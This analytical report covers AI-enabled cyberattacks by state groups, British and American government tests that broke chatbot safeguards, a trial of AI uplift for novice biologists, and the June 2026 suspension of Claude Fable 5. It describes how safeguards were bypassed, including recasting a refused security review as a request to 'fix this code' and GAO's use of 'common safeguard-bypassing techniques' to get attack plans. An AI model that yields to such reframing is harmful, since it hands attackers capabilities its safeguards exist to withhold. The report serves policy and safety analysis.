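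Chinese groups have used the same combination for espionage. The most widely used framework is ARTEX, which appeared in July 2026 as a free tool for penetration testers. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a China-based group that ran ARTEX with DeepSeek and one other commercial model. Over 11 days in October, the group attacked organisations in at least 14 countries. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), it extensively penetrated two Latin American foreign ministries and got into an interior ministry in the Middle East.

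Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations, compared with about 30 for GTG-1002. Reports differ on how many it broke into. The headline of Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026) gives 140 compromised targets, whereas The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) says the attackers planted malware at nine. The figures probably count different things, since an intruder can get into a system without installing anything. Even the nine include targets that any intelligence service would value.

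On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned of similar campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes attackers automating several phases of their intrusions, from reconnaissance to data theft. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) The FBI named no victims and gave no count. The same week CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, said it had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. The Hacker News points out that CISA did not separate attempts from successful break-ins.

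These warnings concern the frameworks more than the models behind them, so it's unclear from them how many of the attackers needed a jailbreak. They do show that attacks like GTG-1002's are no longer rare, and they suggest that blocking a tool achieves little once people have copies. The code-sharing site GitHub removed ARTEX on 8 October, but by late November researchers had found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to legitimate testers.

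### What stronger safeguards could change

Makers of closed models can still apply classifiers and monitoring to resold access, because every request from a reseller's customer goes through the maker's servers. Account checks help much less, because the maker can check only the reseller, not its customers.

Makers could also require proof of authorisation before allowing penetration testing, which would have made GTG-1002's story harder to sustain. A state could set up a front company with convincing papers, but that takes time and leaves evidence for investigators. The requirement would also burden honest testers, particularly those at small firms, who would have to prove who they were or use a weaker model.

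Claude's safeguards have no effect on a copy of DeepSeek running on an attacker's own computer, so their value depends on how much worse the open-weight model is for the job. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, which found it competitive with the American models of the time on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Stronger safeguards on closed models could deny attackers those models' remaining advantage for some months.

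Many attacks don't require the best model available, such as those that look for an old, unrepaired flaw in a ministry's website. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses in the recent incidents were new, and that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Stricter safeguards on Claude would probably have stopped few of these attacks. Such safeguards matter much more against an attacker who is looking for undiscovered flaws, or who needs an agent that can work for days without supervision.

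Stricter safeguards may also make attackers harder to detect. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* notes that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, and that skilled attackers may choose open ones to avoid its monitoring. Anthropic could warn GTG-1002's victims because the operation ran through its servers. CrowdStrike recovered records of Vapor Panda's AI agents only because the group had carelessly exposed its control server. For now the frameworks produce so much traffic that a watchful organisation can usually detect them, but the NCSC warned that future versions might prioritise stealth.

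## British and American government tests of safeguards

GTG-1002 and the groups that followed it got past Claude's safeguards to use the model. Governments also attack safeguards, to learn how well they work. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them with the developers' cooperation and measures how long its experts need to get past them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested covertly in the spring of 2026, trying to get plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Both bodies got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Those results alone don't establish how much a terrorist or a foreign state would gain by doing the same.

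### How long AISI needs to break a model

AISI's red team, which Davies leads, looks for universal jailbreaks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, requires the answers these produce to be nearly as good as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Some of the disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tried at Anthropic would presumably fail this test because they made the answers much worse.

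Because the team has found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, AISI reports how much expert working time each jailbreak took. Davies calls this "a pretty rough metric", but it allows comparisons.

The best-known comparison is between two leading systems released six months apart. Testers tried to get each system to give answers that would help someone misuse biology. They broke the older system's safeguards in ten minutes but needed over seven hours to break the newer one's. A British government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

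That wording is a little generous, because the team broke the older system with an attack that was already public but had to invent a new one for the newer system. Much of the fortyfold difference therefore reflects the extra time it takes to invent an attack rather than look one up. Blocking every published attack still provides real protection, because most people who want to misuse a model can't invent their own. But if someone published the new attack, the next attacker might again need only minutes, until the developer blocked it.

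Biological misuse is also one of the subjects that developers defend most heavily. Davies gave other comparisons that show how uneven the protection was in late 2025:

| What AISI compared | Harder to break | Easier to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | Newer system: over 7 hours | Older system: 10 minutes |
| Two kinds of request to the same model | Biological misuse: about 5 hours | Other harmful requests: about 10 minutes |
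| Recent models from different developers | About 5 hours | About 30 minutes |

According to a summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI has since looked for protection that would still work after the weights are published. In October 2026 it reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but might not withstand further training by others. This result is less encouraging than the one Bengio and colleagues reported for filtering in general, although protein models are a specialised case.

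### Capability and resistance

Davies said that when he entered the field, people expected the problem to shrink by itself as models improved, since a cleverer model should be better at noticing manipulation. AISI tested this idea with data from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked a range of models. For each model, it compared the average success rate of selected attacks with the model's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

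More capable models were slightly more resistant, but the relationship was weak. Differences in GPQA score accounted for just under 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). GPQA is a narrow measure of capability, and Davies called it flawed, so a different test might show a somewhat stronger relationship, but the relationship would have to be much stronger to explain differences as large as those in the table.

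AISI attributes those differences mainly to how much work a company puts into its defences, such as separate classifiers and additional training. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands a disguised request that the weaker model monitoring it does not.

This means that a company can get better protection if it chooses to, but waiting is risky for governments. If developers add abilities faster than defences, each new model gives a successful jailbreaker more capability than the last without being any harder to jailbreak.

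### AISI's results in 2026

AISI was still getting past models' safeguards in 2026. A New York Times reporter watched four AISI experts get instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot that had at first refused (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). The newspaper also reported that the team had recently got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

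Six hours is far longer than the ten minutes Davies gave a few months earlier for requests outside biology. OpenAI may have extended its stronger defences to hacking, which would be sensible given how many attackers now use AI to hack. But the figures are for different models, so they are only loosely comparable.

In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As software does more of the work, results measured in hours of expert labour will need to be read more carefully. A team that spends a month building a tool and then breaks each new model in an afternoon could report either the month or the afternoon as the time required.

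Even seven hours is less than one working day for one specialist. An intelligence service can easily spare that time, so the safeguards AISI tested would not keep a determined state out for long. They are a more serious obstacle to people without such skills, and AISI expects a novice to take far longer to develop a similar attack. The hours also understate the difficulty for a real attacker, because AISI works with the developers, while a criminal making hundreds of suspicious requests risks losing the account and attracting an investigation.

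### What cooperation gives AISI, and what it costs

After each test, AISI gives its results to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. This is probably the most useful part of the arrangement, since attackers can no longer count on a flaw that AISI has reported. AISI says that its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities. In May 2026, Microsoft also agreed to work with AISI on safeguard testing.

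The Institute accepts limits in return for this access. The New York Times notes that it has no regulatory power, does not learn how companies train their leading models, and keeps much of its research private. Its published comparisons do not identify the developers. They show that one company's safeguards held for five hours and another's for thirty minutes, but a ministry choosing between the two cannot find out which is which. Naming the companies would put pressure on the one with weaker safeguards, but it might also end that company's cooperation.

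AISI does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. It argues that strong defences on the most capable models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous ability but attackers can't yet use it easily. Project Glasswing depends on the same idea.

### The covert American test

GAO's test was much simpler than AISI's. Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire had asked the agency to describe how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security and cause economic harm. According to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), investigators consulted experts and chose two scenarios: a bombing intended to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. They identified the four most popular AI platforms from usage statistics and randomly assigned two to each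 scenario.

The companies did not know about the test while it was going on. GAO published its findings in November, labelling the platforms A to D and withholding the prompts and technical instructions.

All four platforms produced a plan, each in less than 12 hours. GAO had not set 12 hours as a limit, and it cautioned that the time could vary with the subject and the user's experience. Every platform's safeguards at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended an account. The testers got round them all with what GAO called "common safeguard-bypassing techniques".

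AISI's specialists spent seven hours on a single system because they wanted a technique that would unlock a whole class of requests in a heavily defended subject. GAO's testers needed only one usable plan from each platform, on subjects that may have had lighter protection. Davies's ten-minute figure for harmful requests outside biology suggests that a patient auditor could get such a plan.

One company gave GAO a breakdown of the more than 300 prompts it had received from the testers. According to Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity, in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), about a third had drawn harmless answers. The model had refused another third and steered the rest towards something less harmful. Walsh thought the company was almost showing off its safeguards, but pointed out that GAO had got the information anyway.

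A calculation shows how both could be right. If the model resisted about 200 of the prompts, and each of those had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the safeguards would work 99% of the time, but the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be about 87%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a tester learns from each refusal. Still, the calculation suggests that closing accounts early may do more good than making each refusal slightly more reliable, because it limits how often someone can try.

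### How GAO judged the plans

GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance, site visits and interviews with experts. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the experts included the commander of a fire department bomb squad in a major metropolitan area. Walsh said experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect.

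*Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that the investigators found mistakes: one plan put roads in the wrong place, and another overlooked an obstacle at the site. A person who visited the place would notice these errors, so they do little to weaken the finding. Undetected errors in technical instructions would matter more, and GAO did not test every step. *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that GAO defined a viable plan as one that a person "would likely be able to carry out".

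The four companies mostly replied that they had improved their products since the spring. Google said GAO had tested earlier models, and OpenAI said much the same about ChatGPT. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. Almost any published test of AI is out of date, but that is a weak defence here because AISI has been breaking the safeguards of successive models for over two years. A newer model's safeguards should be considered better only once someone has tested them.

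Anthropic's reply was more substantive. It accepted that "a determined tester" could get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, the same weakness GTG-1002 had exploited. It said it designs its protections assuming that an attacker can defeat any one of them. But it said it could not verify GAO's findings, and it objected to the comparison between models.

The objection to comparing models is sound. GAO ran one test on each platform, and different platforms received different scenarios, so the results can't show which company has the best safeguards. Walsh acknowledged that the tests were not a statistically significant sample. Even if all four had been repeat trials of a single product, four successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 47% at the 95% confidence level. But one success is enough to support GAO's main conclusion that getting such a plan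 is possible.

### What "viable" proves

Hassan said after the release that a terrorist could log on to an AI platform and leave with "a concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours. GAO's evidence supports this for someone as skilled and persistent as its investigators, but it does not show that the terrorist would have done worse without AI.

GAO says that the information "wasn't new" and that the danger lies in speed. The platforms assembled the information into plans within hours, work that GAO says would otherwise take weeks or months. This claim about uplift may well be correct, since a chatbot can plausibly save a criminal a lot of reading. But the "weeks or months" figure is an estimate, unlike the measured 12 hours, because nobody in the test tried to produce the same plans with a search engine.

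GAO's results lack a comparison with investigators using an ordinary search engine, so they don't show how much AI helped. If those investigators had also produced a viable plan every time, and had needed 15 hours, AI would have saved a would-be attacker an afternoon. If they had failed every time, or had needed two months, the four AI-generated plans would be alarming.

Saving time can matter even when the information is public. Someone who needs two months to prepare may lose interest, confide in a friend or attract police attention in that time. A tool that cuts this to a day could increase the number of attempts without making any single attack worse. A comparison would therefore need to record how long people took to produce a plan as well as whether they produced one.

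Who typed the prompts matters just as much. GAO's investigators had access to experts and knew what a bypass looks like. A person without their experience might give up after the twentieth refusal or miss a serious mistake in a plan.

### A trial with a comparison group

The best direct test of whether AI helps unskilled people do dangerous work is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models of the time as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with access to AI blocked.

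The participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They received training only in safety and in how to use an AI model. They had to work out for themselves which materials and equipment they needed for five tasks, which together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers decided in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed all three of the tasks that formed the core of this process.

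Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction to what people who worry about AI and bioweapons would expect.

So few people finished, however, that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if AI had doubled the number of successes, to about ten, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The researchers' 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it. This rules out the idea that mid-2025 models turned most novices into competent virologists, but not a doubling of the success rate, which would worry anyone responsible for preventing bioterrorism.

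Other measurements point to modest help. In growing cells, one of the three core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with AI also finished that task about six days sooner. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked across the tasks, 21 were reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, although the plausible range again included no benefit. The researchers designed that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

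The participants' experience helps explain why novices accomplished less with the models than the models' capabilities would suggest. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in another task they often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and novices had no good way to recognize the errors. Participants with AI and those without it both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

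AISI's own research found a much larger effect in a written task. Non-experts wrote instructions for a related procedure, recovering a virus, and those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible version compared with those using the internet alone. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that would mean about 54% of the AI group had. AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed.

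A likely explanation is that AI helped novices write a plan much more than it helped them carry one out. GAO's test also ended with a plan, so if the same pattern holds for bombs and power grids, the four viable plans came from the stage at which AI helps most. Laboratory biology takes unusual manual skill, though, so the gap between planning and doing may be smaller for the kinds of attack that take much less.

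Another reason for caution is that the trial ended in August 2025, and the best models have improved considerably since then. The trial measured how much one generation of models helped novices, and it would have to be repeated to measure how much the current generation helps them.

### Bypass and uplift

AISI, GAO and Hong and colleagues measured different things, and public discussion often treats the results as answers to the same question.

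| | AISI | GAO | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who used the models | Expert red-teamers | Government investigators | Novices |
| Safeguards | In place, with the developers cooperating | In place, with the developers unaware | Classifiers switched off |
| What they measured | Expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak | Whether a plan was workable | How many people completed the work |
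| Comparison without AI | None | None | 76 people with the internet alone |
| Main result | Broke every system, in minutes to hours | Workable plans from four platforms out of four | 5.2% succeeded with AI, 6.6% without |

A user bypasses a model's safeguards by getting it to fulfil a forbidden request, but this does not necessarily give the user uplift, meaning an increase in what they can do. In discussing its own results, AISI warns that a model's compliance with harmful requests may not indicate risk, because the answer could be wrong or a novice might not understand it.

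Bypassing a safeguard and gaining uplift can each occur without the other. A jailbreak that extracts a page of a chemistry textbook bypasses a safeguard but provides almost no uplift. A student who asks a model innocent-sounding questions about growing cells, and gets good answers, may receive uplift without bypassing anything. AISI found that some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

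The two measurements are compatible. The harm a safeguard prevents depends on how much the unguarded model would add to an attacker's abilities and how likely the safeguard is to stop that attacker. AISI's hours are evidence about the likelihood of stopping an attacker, and Hong and colleagues provide evidence about what the model would add. Their participants used the model with the classifiers off, so they had roughly what a successful jailbreaker would have had. For novices attempting this kind of work in mid-2025, even a perfect jailbreak would probably have made only a modest difference, and the safeguards were protecting against a danger that had mostly not arrived yet.

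The safeguards are still worth funding. Developers can't build a reliable classifier within a week of discovering that a model has become dangerous, and AISI's results suggest that good protection takes sustained effort. But a headline about a broken safeguard should not, by itself, persuade a government that terrorists have become more capable.

Evidence of actual misuse is similarly mixed. ABC News reports that, according to the authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. However, people carried out such attacks long before chatbots existed. ABC also mentions Anthropic's disclosure that users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with the help of its model. The model's help was apparently not enough.

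A jailbroken AI agent can carry out a hacking attack itself, whereas a novice biologist has to turn a model's advice into laboratory work, and most of Hong's participants failed at that stage. The New York Times reports that in AISI's tests, models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network much faster than a skilled person, who would usually need 20 hours. The six hours that AISI spent on ChatGPT's hacking safeguards may therefore matter more strategically than GAO's four plans, even though Congress gave the plans far more attention.

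A better version of GAO's test would not be difficult to run. One group of investigators would use a jailbroken commercial model, another only a search engine, and a third an open-weight model with its refusals removed. Experts would grade the plans without knowing which tools had produced them. The open-weight group is necessary because anyone can now download such a model, so a search engine alone no longer measures what attackers could do without jailbreaking a commercial model.

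## The American suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak, June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. When AISI breaks a model's safeguards, it tells the developer, which tries to repair them. This jailbreak instead led to a shutdown that left customers worldwide without Fable 5 until 1 July.

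### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two models share the same weights and differ only in their safeguards and in who may use them. Classifiers check requests to Fable 5 for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier flags a request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and tells the user. At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

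Anthropic released Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity classifiers, but only to members of Project Glasswing, so it was relying on knowing its customers instead of screening their requests. Fable 5 was not limited to known customers, and behind its safeguards it still had all the hacking abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell.

In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak. One outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks, some using 30 published jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none.

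But Anthropic also disclosed at launch that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic thought preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, so it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them in time. To help with this, it began keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, which it admitted was unpopular with customers.

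### The safety margin

Anthropic sorts requests about software security into four categories, and calls the middle two *dual use* because both attackers and defenders make them.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
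| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing simple or known flaws, analysing malware | Allow, apart from false alarms |

A classifier set exactly at the boundary between the second and third categories would let some dangerous requests through. Anthropic therefore also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, security workers reported on launch day that they could not get the model to do basic defensive tasks.

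The technical dispute in June was mostly about whether Amazon's researchers had reached anything beyond the safety margin.

### What Amazon's researchers did

The fullest public description of the research comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers gave three Claude models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues. When the researchers asked it to "fix this code" instead, it did. They then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

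This matters because a model must find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker can learn from the repair where the flaw was. A script that checks a repair can also be a step towards an attack on unrepaired copies of the software. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner, in *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, that the researchers had been trying to get past Fable's guardrails so that the underlying Mythos model would find vulnerabilities.

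In one case the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic mentioned this on 30 June, but in its first public account it had said only that the model identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic described the episode as routine defensive work within the safety margin. That seems right for the repairs, but it is a little generous for the demonstration, since Anthropic itself lists writing exploits as high-risk. Still, every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

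### The order of 12 June

Amazon reported the jailbreak to Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then brought up his researchers' finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy did so the same day, but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models.

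The next day officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. The Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

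The two sides describe the day differently. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it considered Fable a threat to national security. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with ...". Both accounts may be true if those hours were all on that Friday.

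The order also covered Mythos 5, which the jailbreak doesn't explain, because vetted partners received that model without the cybersecurity classifiers and so had nothing to bypass. An earlier dispute over who those partners were may explain it better. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, and later added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

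The news site Semafor reported another possible motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had already gained access. Accounts differ substantially on what the group was suspected of doing. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes a suspicion that it had used Amazon's jailbreak. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes suspected access to Mythos, which might have let the group distil the model. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said that the White House had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

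### The dispute over how serious it was

Anthropic argued that the technique gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. It ran Amazon's examples on less capable models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Anthropic also said that Fable 5 had shown none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, such as combining several flaws into a complete attack.

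David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI "czar" who still advised the president, gave the administration's side on 13 June. He wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. He thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was almost certainly serious. Sacks presented this as his belief after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is partly second-hand as well as partisan.

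*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior administration official also blamed the company's reaction to the government's concerns. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. That report supports the second half of Sacks's charge but not the first, and Amodei may have been willing to work on a repair while the model stayed on sale. Ninety minutes is very little time to train and test a new classifier.

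An unnamed official made a better argument than Sacks did. According to Nolan, the official told Axios that other models did not pose the same risk because none exceeded Mythos's level of capability. Anthropic's comparison with Kimi and GPT-5.5 covers only what Amazon's technique had extracted so far. A worse jailbreak would unlock abilities that those models lack, and AISI's early progress suggested that someone might find one. Testers had got round the safeguards within two days of release, and an official who heard this had good reason to worry about the next attempt.

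That worry would justify urgent testing, and perhaps a short pause in sales if the tests went badly. It's a much weaker reason to shut down a model before anyone has shown that the worse jailbreak exists, because every frontier model has safeguards that a future attacker might break.

On 15 June security professionals published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the start-up Corridor and formerly of Facebook, organised the letter. By that afternoon it had about 100 signatories from companies such as Nvidia, Adobe and Google, according to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026). They argued that Mythos was not unique and said that AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits "at superhuman levels since last year". CyberScoop notes that OpenAI's Daybreak, which offers similar abilities, was not subject to the controls.

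The signatories knew the tools well, but they had not read Amazon's paper, as Moussouris acknowledged. Their letter is therefore good evidence of what other models could do, but not of what Amazon had found. Many of them also used these models in their work and wanted them back.

Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. Anthropic chose her and gave it to her, although she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Her company helps others handle software flaws, so she has a professional interest in tools that find them. She also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Someone familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that officials saw her as a "radical Democrat", but that does not address her description of the tests.

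Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing power, so it had little to gain from exaggerating a flaw in Anthropic's product. Jassy's concern was therefore probably sincere. It is less certain who proposed the tests. One of Politico's sources said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

The government could have settled much of this by publishing its evidence, but it published neither the evidence nor the order. The public learned the order's wording on 16 June, when Bloomberg printed the letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had presented their evidence of a jailbreak only verbally. As a result, the public knows about Amazon's findings mainly from Anthropic and from a reviewer Anthropic picked.

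The secrecy also made it harder to rule out a political motive. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over its refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Sacks denied that the order was connected to that dispute, but Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, publicly celebrated it. Senator Warner, who wants compulsory testing of frontier models, asked whether "objective national security concerns" were the real reason for the order.

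Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that a company that keeps calling its product a weapon should expect officials to believe it eventually.

### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules on what American companies may send abroad. New restrictions usually go through a public process, but BIS can impose one immediately with an *"is informed" letter*, which privately notifies a single company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips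 and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic, by contrast, applied to foreigners everywhere.

It reached people inside the United States through the *deemed export* rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's home country. The rule covers a Canadian engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa, for example, but not U.S. citizens or lawful permanent residents.

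The government's legal difficulty is showing that access to Fable 5 counts as a "release" of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a customer sends in text and gets text back, without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

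Commerce could reply that access to a model gives away some of the technology, because customers can distil the model from its answers. But the rules exclude *object code*, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

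Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, gave the government more credit in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He found the legal framework plausible on its face, and clearest for the model's weights. But the weights never leave the company's servers, so a control on them would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees. He thought some dangerous answers might also count as technology, because the rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items such as hacking tools. To block all foreign use, the government would then have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not prevent those answers.

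Rozenshtein also noted that the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The House would have had little need for the bill if existing law already covered them.

The letter raised further doubts when it became public, because it restricted the models without mentioning particular kinds of answer. One of the two provisions it cited concerns military-intelligence uses by a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, which is a strange basis for cutting off Britain and Canada. The other is more relevant, since it allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published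 computer code as protected speech.

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June. It had built its product on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The government lifted the order a week later, so a court no longer had an immediate reason to decide whether using a model is an export.

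### Allies and foreign staff

The order applied equally to a British hospital and a Chinese intelligence officer. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 before the suspension. The order also interrupted testing at AISI, one of the few bodies that might have found a worse jailbreak before others did.

Politicians in Europe concluded that their countries depended too heavily on American companies. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the shutdown a "wake-up call", and the former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity that another country could cut off. Competitors tried to benefit from the shutdown. According to Lawfare, Japan's leading AI laboratory, Sakana, advertised a new model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the American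 defence contractor Palantir encouraged customers to use open-weight models to keep control of their systems. Neither example shows how many customers left. But if foreign governments move to Chinese open-weight models for fear of another shutdown, the United States will lose influence because of a measure it adopted to protect its power.

The order even barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models they worked on. Rozenshtein pointed out that these employees might include researchers the company needed to fix the jailbreak. A lasting rule would do more harm, because it would make foreign researchers difficult to employ at any frontier company. Hendrycks and colleagues advised against trying to secure weights from China for the same reason. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected many Chinese-born researchers to go home. Eighteen days is too short to test that prediction.

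Other employers would also have had to sort their staff by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that a foreign employee might unknowingly use a controlled model through an internal tool that automatically passes requests to it.

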